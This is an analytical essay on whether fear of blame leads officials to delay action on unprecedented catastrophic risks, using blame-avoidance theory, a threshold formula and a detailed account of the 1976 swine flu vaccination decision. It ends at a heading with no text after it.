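# Does fear of blame push decision-makers towards inaction on unprecedented catastrophic risks?

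## The argument for inaction and the objection to it

Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for what officeholders do to protect themselves when something has gone wrong or may soon go wrong. It matters for catastrophic risk because particular people, such as a minister, the head of a regulator or a chief executive, decide how governments and companies respond to a warning. If they expect acting on a false warning to hurt their careers more than ignoring a correct one, they have a reason to wait that has nothing to do with the public interest. One view is that they usually face this incentive, especially when the danger has no precedent, as with an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. The opposing view is that officials who miss a disaster lose their posts often enough for everyone in office to know it, and that frightened agencies tend to ban and evacuate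 too much.

Suppose scientists at a national safety regulator tell the head of the agency that a new industrial process, already running at forty plants, might cause an accident that kills hundreds of thousands of people. No such accident has ever happened. The scientists put the chance at about one in twenty over the next few years, but they disagree about that figure. She can close the plants, which would cost several billion and eliminate thousands of jobs, or she can commission more research and leave them running. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether she closes the plants and whether the process would cause an accident if left running.

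| | The catastrophe would have come | It would not have come |
|---|---|---|
| She acts | Averted catastrophe | False alarm |
| She waits | Miss | Correct wait |

If she closes the plants and no accident follows, the public can't tell whether she saved hundreds of thousands of lives or wasted several billion, and she may never find out herself. The table also leaves out the case in which she acts but the catastrophe happens anyway because the order was too weak or too late. She would then at least have a record of having tried.

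Her *blame cost* is what she personally loses when others hold her responsible for an outcome: office, reputation, money, liberty or, for a politician, votes. It can differ greatly from society's loss. For example, a regulator who closes forty plants unnecessarily loses her job, while the country loses billions. *Attributability* is the chance that people trace an outcome to her in particular. A *novel risk* is a kind of risk that has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can judge her conduct against an earlier case.

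*Escalation* means moving a warning upward into binding action. The steps are raising the alarm, convening the people with authority, declaring an emergency, and pausing or restricting the activity. The risk of blame differs between steps. A junior scientist who escalates by sending a report to the regulator also protects himself, because someone else must now make the decision. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to pass a warning quickly up through an organisation, and then lead those at the top to delay acting on it.

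### How officeholders avoid blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver gave the idea the form that later scholars took up. He argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. He called this the voters' negativity bias. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver distinguished two tendencies behind it. People weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named loss aversion. They also pay more attention to bad news than to good.

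Neither habit favours waiting by itself, because both acting and doing nothing can cause losses, whether a closed plant or a dead city. Weaver's account gives a reason to wait only if we also assume that the losses from acting are easier to see, or easier to blame on someone, than the losses from doing nothing.

The tactics that Weaver listed have the same ambiguity. Some clearly favour delay, such as keeping a dangerous subject off the agenda or passing the buck to another body. Finding a scapegoat is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. But he also listed "jumping on the bandwagon", or switching to the popular side, which can lead to action or inaction depending on what the public wants. If voters are frightened enough, a politician who fears blame will close the plants immediately.

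Politicians do sometimes impose painful measures despite the risk of blame. Weaver described two ways they distance themselves from such decisions. A commission can settle a bargain behind closed doors, so that both parties can endorse the result together. An automatic trigger can bring in an unpopular change when a measured quantity passes a set level, leaving politicians with what he called "clean hands". His main example of success is the commission behind the American Social Security reform of 1983. It nearly failed, and it worked under the pressure of a programme that was months away from being unable to pay full benefits. Novel risks seldom come with such a deadline. Triggers are not reliable either. Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts in the run-up to elections.

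Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, connected blame with the study of risk. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (Hood 2002) repeats a saying among anthropologists that there is "no such thing as a blame-free risk". His later work *The Blame Game* describes how officials avoid blame through presentation or "spin", the design of their organisations, and the operating routines they set. The regulator could use all three. She could tell the press that the report is one of several under review, hand it to an advisory committee, or adopt a rule that her agency closes a plant only after a confirmed incident. Such a rule sounds prudent, but it would prevent her from acting in time if no smaller incidents came before the catastrophe.

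Expert committees protect politicians from blame less reliably than they appear to. Hood described a dilemma that the British controversy over BSE, or "mad cow disease", had exposed. If politicians pick advisers from one school of thought, the advisers will probably agree, and politicians can blame them for a bad judgement. But the narrower the choice, the more likely outside experts are to dispute the advice, and then the politicians share the blame. Experts are likely to be divided about a novel risk from the start.

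Officials try to avoid blame both before and after an event, but they reason differently at each stage. Beforehand they work quietly, by delegating decisions, arranging rules and keeping subjects off the agenda. They limit these efforts because an official who hands a decision away also gives up the credit if it turns out well. Afterwards the contest is public, and they do all they can to escape blame, through justifications, inquiries, symbolic reforms and the demotion of subordinates. The argument for inaction concerns the earlier stage, when the regulator has the report and nothing has happened, but the evidence about who gets punished comes from the later one. Later punishment can affect her decision only through her expectations. If she underestimates the punishment for missing a real threat, a long history of ministers being punished will not change her decision.

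### Why waiting may be the safer choice

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Early action has identifiable losers and an identifiable author. The owners and workers of the forty plants know what they have lost and who signed the order.
2. Nobody can see an averted catastrophe. The author of a successful action therefore faces much the same complaints as the author of a false alarm.
3. When a novel catastrophe does come, many people share the responsibility, or the lack of precedent excuses them.
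4. The worst catastrophes leave no one to assign blame and no one to receive it.
5. A decision-maker facing a novel catastrophic risk is therefore personally safer if she waits.

Together, the first two claims mean that acting does her some harm whether or not the catastrophe was coming. Waiting does her no harm if it was never coming, which her own staff estimate is 95% likely. Timing also favours waiting, because complaints about the closure arrive within days, while the accident, if it comes, may fall in a successor's term.

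An appointed official may gain little even from a visible success. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reported research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that elected officials given performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data suggested poor performance. This removes a possible reward for acting. It does not protect an official who waits and is wrong, though, because failing to act on a real threat is poor performance on any measure.

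Scholars have made versions of this argument about ordinary policy. Howlett (2014) applied it to climate change in *Why are Policy Innovations Rare and so Often Negative?*, arguing that policymakers in democracies are highly averse to risk and so unlikely to act unless the circumstances and the nature of the problem are favourable. He took this view of policymakers from Hood, so his paper is better read as an application of the theory than as a separate test of it. Trein and Vagionaki went further in *Why policy failure is a prerequisite for innovation in the public sector*, arguing that because voters are short-sighted, decision-makers avoid blame and problems are ill-defined, governments often have to fail before they learn. In a summary for the blog of the journal Policy & Politics, they wrote that non-trivial changes are unlikely before an existing policy "has failed visibly".

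Governments can survive learning from visible failures in schools or pensions, although those failures do damage. With a catastrophic risk, the first visible failure may be the catastrophe itself. Governments can then learn in time only if smaller accidents happen first and someone treats them as failures.

The claim that the worst catastrophes leave no one to assign blame covers fewer cases than the rest of the argument. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the resulting weakness of future punishment "underdeterrence", and it applies in full only to disasters that would destroy courts, parliaments and newspapers. An accident that killed 300,000 people in a country of 60 million would leave many people able to investigate it. For such an accident, the argument has to rest on responsibility being shared or excused, which is a claim about how people judge and can therefore be tested.

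The conclusion also does not follow from the premises by logic alone. The premises establish that something reduces the blame for missing a catastrophe, but not that this blame falls below the blame for a false alarm. How likely the catastrophe must be before acting is safer for the decision-maker depends on how the two compare. A regulator who would face a month of bad press for a false alarm and prison for a miss might well close the plants at a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe.

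### Why a miss may cost more

People who raise this objection accept that early action has drawbacks and that the public rarely thanks anyone for preventing a disaster. But they argue that waiting has significant drawbacks too.

1. Survivors investigate. After a major disaster, inquiries, courts and journalists reconstruct who knew what and when.
2. Severity raises blame. The greater the harm, the more people demand that someone answer for it.
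3. Careers end. Heads of government dismiss ministers to save themselves, boards dismiss executives, and prosecutors sometimes follow.
4. An official who has received a serious warning is therefore personally safer if she acts on it, or at least passes it on.

An investigation can weaken a regulator's hope of sharing responsibility. Before an accident she is one of dozens of people who might have acted, but an inquiry afterwards finds a dated report addressed to her. That written warning lets the inquiry attribute the failure to act to her personally, even if no accident of the kind had ever happened before.

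BSE is a useful case because the danger to people who ate beef was new. It still led to what Hood called a "blockbuster" report in sixteen volumes, and he noted that some Conservative ministers were blamed for rashly declaring beef safe. The case does not clearly support either side. The ministers were blamed even though the risk was new, but they had reassured the public rather than just waited, so the mistake could be traced to their own statements. An official who had said nothing might have fared better.

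The incoming Labour government, anxious to avoid the same blame, then banned the sale of beef on the bone. Public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it took effect. Fear of being blamed for missing a threat had led the government to act, and it was then blamed for acting, as the argument for inaction would lead one to expect.

People also blame their rulers for things that no ruler caused. Hood mentioned the Chinese tradition of holding the emperor responsible for natural disasters. In autumn 2000, British fuel prices rose while OPEC was limiting production and the world oil price was rising, yet 63 per cent of respondents in one poll said they blamed the British government most. Voters who blame a government for petrol prices may not excuse a minister who had been warned of a catastrophe merely because it was the first of its kind. However, the poll does not show that such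 blame would lead to a minister's dismissal.

Handling a crisis well afterwards may recover only part of the lost public support. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) used survey experiments to compare executives who accept blame after a crisis with those who shift it to others. Accepting blame did more for public support because it improved respondents' view of the executive's leadership. But elected executives gained even more support by avoiding the crisis. This counts against the idea that a politician can wait and rely on spreading the blame later. However, the experiments measured approval, and avoiding the crisis did not carry the large, visible cost that troubles the regulator.

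The argument and the objection therefore apply best to different catastrophes. The objection is most persuasive for a disaster that is terrible but survivable, with a documented warning and one responsible office. It becomes less persuasive as warnings get vaguer and more bodies share responsibility, and it has little force when nobody would survive to hold an inquiry.

### What would make the pull systematic

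Blame *systematically* favours inaction only if it does so for most novel risks and in most of the offices that decide about them. A few striking cases or dismissed ministers cannot settle whether it does. The cases people remember are also a poor sample, because failures to act on real threats become famous, while false alarms are remembered mainly by the people they harmed, and hardly anyone records a decision to wait that proved correct.

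Decision-makers face different pressures from blame depending on their office. Weaver wrote about politicians, who answer to voters. The head of a regulator answers to a minister and perhaps a court, and a chief executive answers to the board of a company that loses money with every week of delay. An adviser who can warn but not decide has almost nothing to lose by warning. If blame pushed politicians towards waiting and safety agencies towards ordering closures, each group would show a regular pattern, but no pattern would hold for decision-makers in general. A slight pull towards waiting, present nearly everywhere, would count as systematic but might still change few decisions.

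People do not always do what their incentives favour. An official may know that waiting is safer for her and still close the plants, out of conviction or a sense of duty. Another may wait for reasons unconnected with blame. *Understanding why policymakers 'do nothing'* (2019), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), lists five types of inaction that Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart distinguished: calculated, ideological, imposed, reluctant and inadvertent. Fear of blame fits best under calculated inaction, but even there an official may be waiting because she honestly judges the evidence too thin, and waiting is sometimes the right policy.

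Researchers have not closed this gap. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, observes that analysts often cite blame and credit as motives, though the status of both remains poorly understood. Officials do seem to take blame and credit seriously. Hood's chapter *Risk and government* (2011), in a volume edited by Skinns, Scott and Cox, cites estimates that high officeholders spend half their time or more on media presentation, though they say they would rather attend to the large questions. But media presentation is a way to seek credit as well as to avoid blame. Successful blame avoidance is also hard to observe, because if an official keeps a warning off the agenda and no disaster follows, there is no scandal to study. Counting instances of inaction will not show how much of it fear of blame explains. Comparing officials who received similar warnings but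 stood to lose different amounts by being wrong would be more informative.

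## Comparing the blame for a false alarm with the blame for a miss

What an official stands to lose by being wrong depends on several separate facts, and two people who disagree about blame may really disagree about only one of them. A short formula shows how much each fact matters. It compares the blame the regulator can expect if she closes the forty plants with the blame she can expect if she leaves them running, and it needs six quantities:

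- *p* is the chance that the catastrophe comes if she waits.
- *F* is the blame cost of a false alarm.
- *M* is the blame cost of a miss, once people hold her responsible for it.
- *a* is attributability, here the chance that people pin the miss on her in particular.
- *s* is the chance that people able to blame her survive the catastrophe.
- *e* is the chance that, after an averted catastrophe, someone can show that the danger was real.

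F and M measure personal loss in the same unit, and the other four variables are probabilities. To keep the formula short, we assume that closing the plants always prevents the accident and that nobody ever credits her for it.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose she closes the plants. With probability 1 − p the accident was never coming, so the closure is a false alarm and costs her F. With probability p she has averted a catastrophe. If someone can then show that the danger was real, she loses nothing. If nobody can, onlookers take the closure for a false alarm and she pays F anyway. Her expected blame from acting is therefore

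F(1 − p) + F·p(1 − e) = F(1 − pe).

If the decision-maker waits, she is blamed only if the accident happens, her critics survive it, and they trace the failure to her. Her expected blame is therefore p·a·s·M.

Acting is safer for her when F(1 − pe) is less than p·a·s·M. Adding F·p·e to both sides gives F < p(a·s·M + e·F), and dividing by the bracket gives

p > F / (a·s·M + e·F).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Above it, she risks less blame by acting, and below it, by waiting. When a·s·M is smaller than F(1 − e), the threshold exceeds 1, so she risks less blame by waiting even if she is certain that the catastrophe is coming.

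Medical researchers use a similar formula. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* starts from the same four outcomes, in which a doctor treats or does not treat a patient who does or does not need it. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* sets the threshold for treatment at 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the regret of failing to treat and H is the regret of treating harmfully. The blame formula is the same when e is 1, with a·s·M in place of B and F in place of H. The medical formula assumes that the doctor never regrets a treatment the patient needed, whereas the regulator can lose her job for a closure the country needed.

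### Four invented cases

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of any real hazard. F is 1 throughout, so an M of 10 means that blame for a miss would hurt her ten times as much as blame for a false alarm.

| Case | M | a | s | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | about 12% |
| Novel hazard, shared responsibility | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | about 48% |
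| Novel hazard, critics may not survive | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | none (the formula gives 1.11) |
| Novel hazard, heavier penalty | 40 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | about 12% |

The threshold for the known hazard is 1/(8 + 0.5), or about 12%. Novelty and shared responsibility raise it to 1/(2 + 0.1), or about 48%. Most of the rise comes from attributability, since cutting a from 0.8 to 0.2 while leaving e at 0.5 would already give 40%. If her critics had only a 40% chance of surviving, she would expect less blame for waiting (0.8) than for acting (0.9) even if catastrophe were certain, which is the effect Wiener calls underdeterrence.

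The heavier penalty brings the threshold back to 12%, because a and M enter the formula only as a product. Severity can therefore cancel the discount for novelty, but only if blame grows with harm. That growth is limited because a person can lose only so much. For example, a regulator can't serve a prison sentence a hundred times as long for an accident that kills 300,000 people as for one that kills 3,000.

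In some settings, greater severity may not make action more likely. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, modelled an elected official who learns privately whether the risk of a disaster is high or low. Voters infer what he learned from his spending on prevention, and judge his competence by whether events match it. If a disaster during his term is less likely than not even when the risk is high, an official who prepares for one will probably look mistaken by the next election. He therefore spends as if the risk were low, however great the damage would be, because he would lose the election for looking wrong in either direction. The blame formula gives the same result if M equals F and a, s and e are all 1, since the threshold is then 50%. Benoît and Dubra gave the example of New Orleans, where the historical record implied a 2.4% chance of a Category 5 hurricane in any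 four-year term.

Society's threshold for closing the plants is usually far lower than any of these. Suppose closing them costs five billion, the accident would kill 300,000 people, and the government values preventing one death at five million. Closing them is worthwhile once the chance of an accident passes about 0.3%. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay prompted by the debate over AI risk, argues that the worse a failure could be, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. He admits that a large enough imagined harm might then seem to prohibit almost anything, and answers that people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. His bar is for taking a risk seriously, which costs much less than closing forty plants. The regulator's probability of one in twenty falls well above 0.3% but below 12%, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame would wait even when the hazard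 is known, although closing the plants would be better for the public.

Price also points to a difference between familiar and novel risks that holding F at 1 conceals. Hospitals and airlines have turned their experience of familiar risks into checklists, and emergency rooms deliberately accept many false alarms about heart attacks to miss few real ones. A doctor who follows such a procedure has little to fear from a false alarm. A regulator facing a novel risk has no checklist, so the decision is more clearly her own. If novelty doubled F as well as lowering a, the 48% in the table would become 91%.

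### Why an averted catastrophe looks like waste

If closing the plants prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster that would have justified the closure. Cherry's *The Curse of Intangibility*, a paper still in progress, separates three obstacles to getting credit: people may be unable to observe an outcome, to distinguish it from noise, or to attribute it to a cause. A successful closure faces all three, because no disaster is seen, none was seen in earlier years either, and its absence could have many explanations. The paper predicts too little spending on prevention as a result, but calls for experiments to explain the behaviour behind it.

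People also draw comfort from near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers count near misses as successes and so fail to learn from them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate a danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article from AIHA, the American industrial hygienists' association, describes the alternative interpretation, that only luck prevented the accident. That interpretation does not make people less careful. So e depends partly on what kind of evidence survives. If inspectors found a safety valve near failure in a closed plant, the regulator could show how close the plant had come to an accident.

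If a neighbouring country kept the same process running and suffered the accident, she could also point to that, and few people would still call her closure a waste. She could not make this comparison for a catastrophe that threatens the whole world, because her own country would suffer it too.

Comparisons can also count against the people who acted, as they did after the Y2K scare. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and people feared this would cause widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Estimates of spending on the problem were 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia and as much as 500 billion US dollars worldwide. Yet Italy, whose official coordinating body first met only in February 1999, had no serious trouble either. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money was wasted. He had been one of the few public sceptics beforehand, so he was judging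 a dispute in which he had taken a side.

The people who had recommended the spending suffered very little for it. As Quiggin explained, they could always credit a quiet new year to the repairs, while anyone who had advised fixing faults as they appeared would have risked blame for every breakdown. The formula doesn't account for this, because it applies F to every false alarm. If onlookers mistake false alarms for successes, F falls towards zero and so does the threshold. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind about whether the repairs had averted a disaster.

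Doubt about what would have happened therefore favours waiting only if onlookers assume that the action was unnecessary. They sometimes have good reason to. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* (Forand, 2015) models an agency that knows how serious a problem is and can divert money meant for solving it. Whoever sets its budget must either fund some trivial problems or wait for disasters that prove the need. In Gailmard and Patty's (2019) model, politicians know their own motives but voters do not, and the resulting suspicion can lead even fully rational voters to punish incumbents who spend more on preventing disasters, whether or not the alarm proves false. Voters do this even though they know that current spending is too low.

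Thousands of organisations shared the decision to make the Y2K repairs, and the work did not require anyone to shut down an industry. The regulator alone would order the plant closure, which would have obvious losers, so she probably can't count on being judged as generously.

### What the formula leaves out

Like the table of four outcomes, the formula omits action that proves too weak or too late. The regulator may then be blamed for the inadequate action as well as for the disruption it caused. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) counts an alert as missed if it arrives too late for the necessary response.

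Credit lowers the threshold for both hazards. Suppose the decision-maker gained 5 units of reputation whenever someone showed that the danger had been real. The threshold would drop from 12% to 9% for the known hazard, and from 48% to 38% for the novel hazard with shared responsibility. The second threshold would remain high because the novel danger is hard to demonstrate, so she would seldom receive the credit.

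Delay has the opposite effect. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models how managers of a British hospital trust decide whether to act on a report of wrongdoing. Their liability for not acting is lower when exposure is less likely or would come later. If the regulator gave a distant punishment half the weight of an immediate one, the threshold for acting on the known hazard would rise from 12% to 22%.

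The formula does not include conscience, duty or her own survival. The third case in the table therefore shows only that blame gives her no reason to act. A catastrophe that would kill her critics would probably kill her too, so fear for her own life or her family's might give her a very strong reason to act.

She also has options between closing every plant and doing nothing. Suppose a two-week shutdown for inspection carried a tenth of the blame of full closure. If it prevented the accident as reliably as full closure, the threshold for the novel hazard with shared responsibility would fall from 48% to 5%, which is her staff's estimate. If it prevented only half of such accidents, the threshold would be about 10%. Small, reversible steps can therefore change whether blame favours action or inaction, provided they reduce the danger enough.

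### How estimates go wrong

The most serious mistake is to judge from famous cases. Suppose that, after ten similar misses, two inquiries name a culprit whose downfall everyone remembers and the other eight blame "the system". Someone who remembers only the two will estimate a as 1 instead of 0.2. For the novel hazard with shared responsibility, that error lowers the threshold from 48% to 10%. Judging from famous cases can also inflate F, if the false alarms that people remember are the ones that ended careers.

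M is the loss to someone whom people hold responsible. An average over every minister in office during a disaster already includes those who escaped blame, so multiplying that average by a counts their escape twice and makes waiting look safer than it is.

Officials act on guesses about what their overseers notice, and those guesses may be wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that a decision-maker who dislikes risk may prefer whichever error is less visible to those checking the work. Politicians may also overestimate F, since Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that a majority supports prevention despite its trade-offs.

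Estimates of p can be even worse. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had launched successfully 24 times, and Benoît and Dubra show how such a run can make people more confident and less careful.

Rough numbers are often good enough, however. If M is 10, the threshold is at least 9% whatever the values of a, s and e. A regulator who puts the danger at 5% can therefore expect less blame if she waits, whatever she believes about survivors or shared responsibility. Even if she were certain to be held responsible for a miss and vindicated after an averted catastrophe, M would have to exceed 19 for closing the plants to carry less expected blame at that probability.

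## Estimating what early action costs those who take it

In February 1976 a recruit with a respiratory illness died at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Laboratory tests found a swine flu virus related to the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. By October the American government was offering a vaccine to the whole population. Joseph Califano, who became federal health secretary in 1977, asked Richard Neustadt, an expert on the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out how his predecessors had reached that decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) quotes officials at several levels on what they had expected people to blame them for, which makes the case unusually useful for studying fear of blame. But the officials gave those interviews after the pandemic had failed to arrive, so they may have remembered more doubt than they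 felt at the time.

### Fear of a miss in 1976

The evidence of danger was thin. By March investigators knew of one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits who had apparently caught the virus without falling ill, all at the one camp. They found no person-to-person spread anywhere else in the world. On 10 March outside experts met to advise the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that fights epidemics. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, although one prominent virologist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely. They didn't debate these figures, which they regarded as personal judgement rather than science.

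The CDC's staff had already discussed what the decision might do to their agency. One of them told Neustadt and Fineberg that if a pandemic came, millions might be angry because they couldn't get a shot, or because they caught something else and thought the shot had failed. If no pandemic came, critics would accuse the CDC of wasting money and crying wolf. He called it "a no-win situation". The formula for the threshold leaves out the blame he expected for acting even if the danger was real. Fear of blame gave the staff no clear direction, and their professional commitment to preventing disease decided the matter for them.

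Russell Alexander, one of the outside experts, wanted a middle course of making the vaccine but settling what evidence would justify using it and what would justify storing it. CDC staff objected on practical grounds, because immunity took two weeks to develop after a shot and air travel could spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could respond. But two senior health officials, John Seal and Harry Meyer, also talked to the CDC's director, David Sencer, and one of them raised a different concern, that if people died, the public would learn that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator".

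Storing the vaccine would have reduced the blame for a false alarm, since nobody would have received an unnecessary injection. But if the disease had spread, officials would have been easier to blame, because everyone would have known that they had the vaccine and held it back. Officials may therefore find a cautious half-measure less attractive than its low cost suggests.

Sencer then wrote a nine-page memorandum setting out four options, from doing nothing to vaccinating everyone. One argument he listed against doing nothing was that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". He described a pandemic as a "strong possibility" and asked for a decision within about two weeks, because manufacturers had to secure eggs to grow the vaccine in. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the memorandum read as if he had designed it to force approval,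 although his colleagues doubted he had meant to.

The officials above Sencer feared being blamed if they rejected his advice. David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero, and thought that was enough to justify acting. "You can't face the electorate later," he told two scholars, and explain that you had declined to spend the money because the chance was only two or five per cent. One of President Gerald Ford's aides expected Sencer's memorandum to leak if the president rejected its advice. "That memo's a gun to our head," he recalled thinking. Because the warning was in writing, people would almost certainly have blamed Ford if he had ignored it and a pandemic had followed.

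The formula gives a rough idea of how much worse than a false alarm a miss must have seemed. Suppose Ford was certain to be blamed for a miss, and a pandemic in other countries would have shown Americans that the danger was real. At a 5% chance of a pandemic, the blame for a miss then had to be more than 19 times the blame for a false alarm, as in the regulator's case. At 20% the figure is more than 4 times, and at 2% more than 49 times.

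Those ratios hold only if fear of blame was the only motive, and there were others. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that Ford wanted to protect public health and was not playing party politics. Mathews already favoured immunisation programmes. Several of the outside experts saw a chance to prove the value of preventive medicine. Their enthusiasm could have led to the same decision even if officials had thought the two kinds of blame much closer to equal.

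Ford also tried to share the responsibility for acting. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, wanted scientists to commit themselves publicly, so on 24 March the president gathered a group of them in the Cabinet Room and asked for a show of hands, and all of them raised their hands. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to see any doubters alone. One expert later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced the programme that afternoon with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines, beside him.

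The argument for inaction depends on one identifiable person being responsible for early action, and a leader can make that less true by recruiting others first. This didn't work especially well for Ford. Most of the scientists the two scholars interviewed thought he had staged the meeting, and some television reporters suspected from the start that his motives were political.

### Who paid for the false alarm

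Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. No pandemic came. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because the CDC's monitoring had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. *Swine flu 'debacle' of 1976 is recalled*, a 2009 Los Angeles Times article, reported that more than 500 people were thought to have developed the syndrome after vaccination and that 25 of them had died.

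Ford lost the presidential election that November, but the vaccine programme had hardly been an issue in the campaign, according to *Califano Comes In*, a later chapter of the same study. The new administration's health secretary, Califano, wanted to replace the leaders of the health agencies. That almost automatically ruled out keeping Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary who had championed the programme, whatever his record. Sencer lost the post he had held for more than ten years for the same reason.

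In the chapter's account, swine flu was only part of why Sencer lost his job, though people often say it was the reason. Califano's team thought that he had run the CDC for too long, that swine flu had made him less effective, and that the change of government was a convenient moment to replace him. Califano still seems to have placed some value on Sencer's judgement. He praised Sencer's service, chose Sencer's own assistant director to replace him, and accepted his recommendation to release some of the stored vaccine for people at high risk from another strain. But reporters who saw the two men talking at a public meeting on the day the news leaked assumed that Califano was sacrificing Sencer to distance himself from the programme. Other health officials who were watching may have concluded that Sencer was punished more harshly for the programme than he was.

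The punishment was also uneven. Ford had endorsed the programme on national television, yet it did him little identifiable harm. Sencer, the career official who had written the memorandum, lost his post, but not his liberty or, so far as the study records, any money. In the formula, F for someone in Sencer's position might therefore be the loss of a senior post and lasting damage to his reputation, while for Ford it was much smaller.

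Even Sencer's loss doesn't show what a false alarm alone does to a decision-maker, because the vaccine had also injured people. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argued that the small risk from the vaccine would have seemed unimportant if the virus had spread. They were probably right, because people accept vaccine injuries more readily when the vaccine protects them from a pandemic than when it turns out to be unnecessary. An unnecessary early action that hurts nobody should therefore do less harm to the person who took it.

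Other troubles had little to do with whether the alarm was false. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against lawsuits, and Sencer and Millar thought this refusal had made the public suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. Newspapers mistakenly gave the programme's cost as 1.9 billion dollars, about fourteen times the 137 million allotted to it, because Congress had included that money in a larger spending bill.

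The CDC may have suffered more lasting harm than any of its officials. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion. They expected people to accuse it of crying wolf when it next proposed something new. If so, one official's false alarm makes it harder for later officials to act. The effect can last, at least among some of the public. In 2009, during a new outbreak of swine flu, a man who had been at high school in 1976 told the Los Angeles Times that he had thought the first alarm "a bunch of baloney" and would refuse any new vaccine.

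Sencer remained convinced that acting had been right. He and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme under him, were judging their own work when they wrote that, with lives at stake, "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". They added that health officials need personal courage to take such risks, thereby conceding that the risk to the official is real. They also admitted that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserved serious debate.

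The case therefore supports each side on a different point. At every level above the CDC's staff, fear of being blamed for a miss pushed officials towards acting on a low probability, which the argument for inaction does not predict. But the official most responsible for the false alarm then suffered for it, as that argument predicts. The officials of 1976 had no similar failure to look back on, whereas anyone proposing mass vaccination after 1977 had good reason to expect a higher F than Sencer had expected.

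### How the memory of 1918 shaped the decision

Pandemic influenza was already a known risk in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg put the death toll of the 1918 pandemic at about 20 million worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. Milder pandemics followed in 1957 and 1968, and many specialists believed a new one came roughly every eleven years. Kilbourne published an article warning of the next pandemic just as the CDC was identifying the virus from Fort Dix.

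Several of the officials had also heard about the 1918 pandemic from their families. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him terrible stories about it. When an official described the new virus at Mathews's daily staff meeting, people began telling stories about 1918. Mathews gave Ford a copy of a new history of that pandemic.

The memory of 1918 also seems to have distorted the estimates as officials passed them upwards over five days. Most of the experts had thought the virus had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of spreading, and none explicitly expected it to be as deadly as in 1918. Sencer wrote of a strong possibility and included the deaths of 1918 among his facts. After meeting him, Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

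Accounts differ on who brought the 1918 pandemic into the discussion. Sencer and Millar wrote thirty years later that the CDC had deliberately played it down, and that a member of Mathews's staff had raised it with the White House. But Sencer's memorandum is better evidence than a participant's later recollection. Neustadt and Fineberg quoted the memorandum, which lists the virus's relation to the pandemic that "killed 450,000 people" as its second fact.

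Some of the situation was new. Scientists had never seen a virus pass between people as this one had at Fort Dix and then apparently disappear. Nobody had tried to vaccinate an entire country against influenza before a pandemic arrived, and the link between influenza vaccination and Guillain-Barré syndrome was unknown. Officials could vividly picture failing to prepare for a pandemic because they had experience of pandemics, but the remedy was untested and they had much less to go on in imagining how a false alarm might go wrong. Ford's advisers warned him that he might look like a spendthrift or an alarmist, but nobody warned him about serious side effects or the manufacturers' fear of lawsuits.

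With a novel risk, that imbalance might be reversed. A regulator considering closing forty plants can easily picture the angry workers, because she has seen plants close before, but she has no earlier accident of this kind to picture. The 1976 decision is therefore weak evidence that officials would act on a similar probability without a precedent.

It still has some value as evidence. Mathews said he had to respond because the warning came from the centre of scientific opinion, and that he might have been able to avoid responding if it had come from people far outside it. Agreement among experts could put the same pressure on a minister who had never heard of such a disaster. But experts are less likely to agree about a novel risk, so the pressure would probably be weaker in most cases.

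### Three shorter cases

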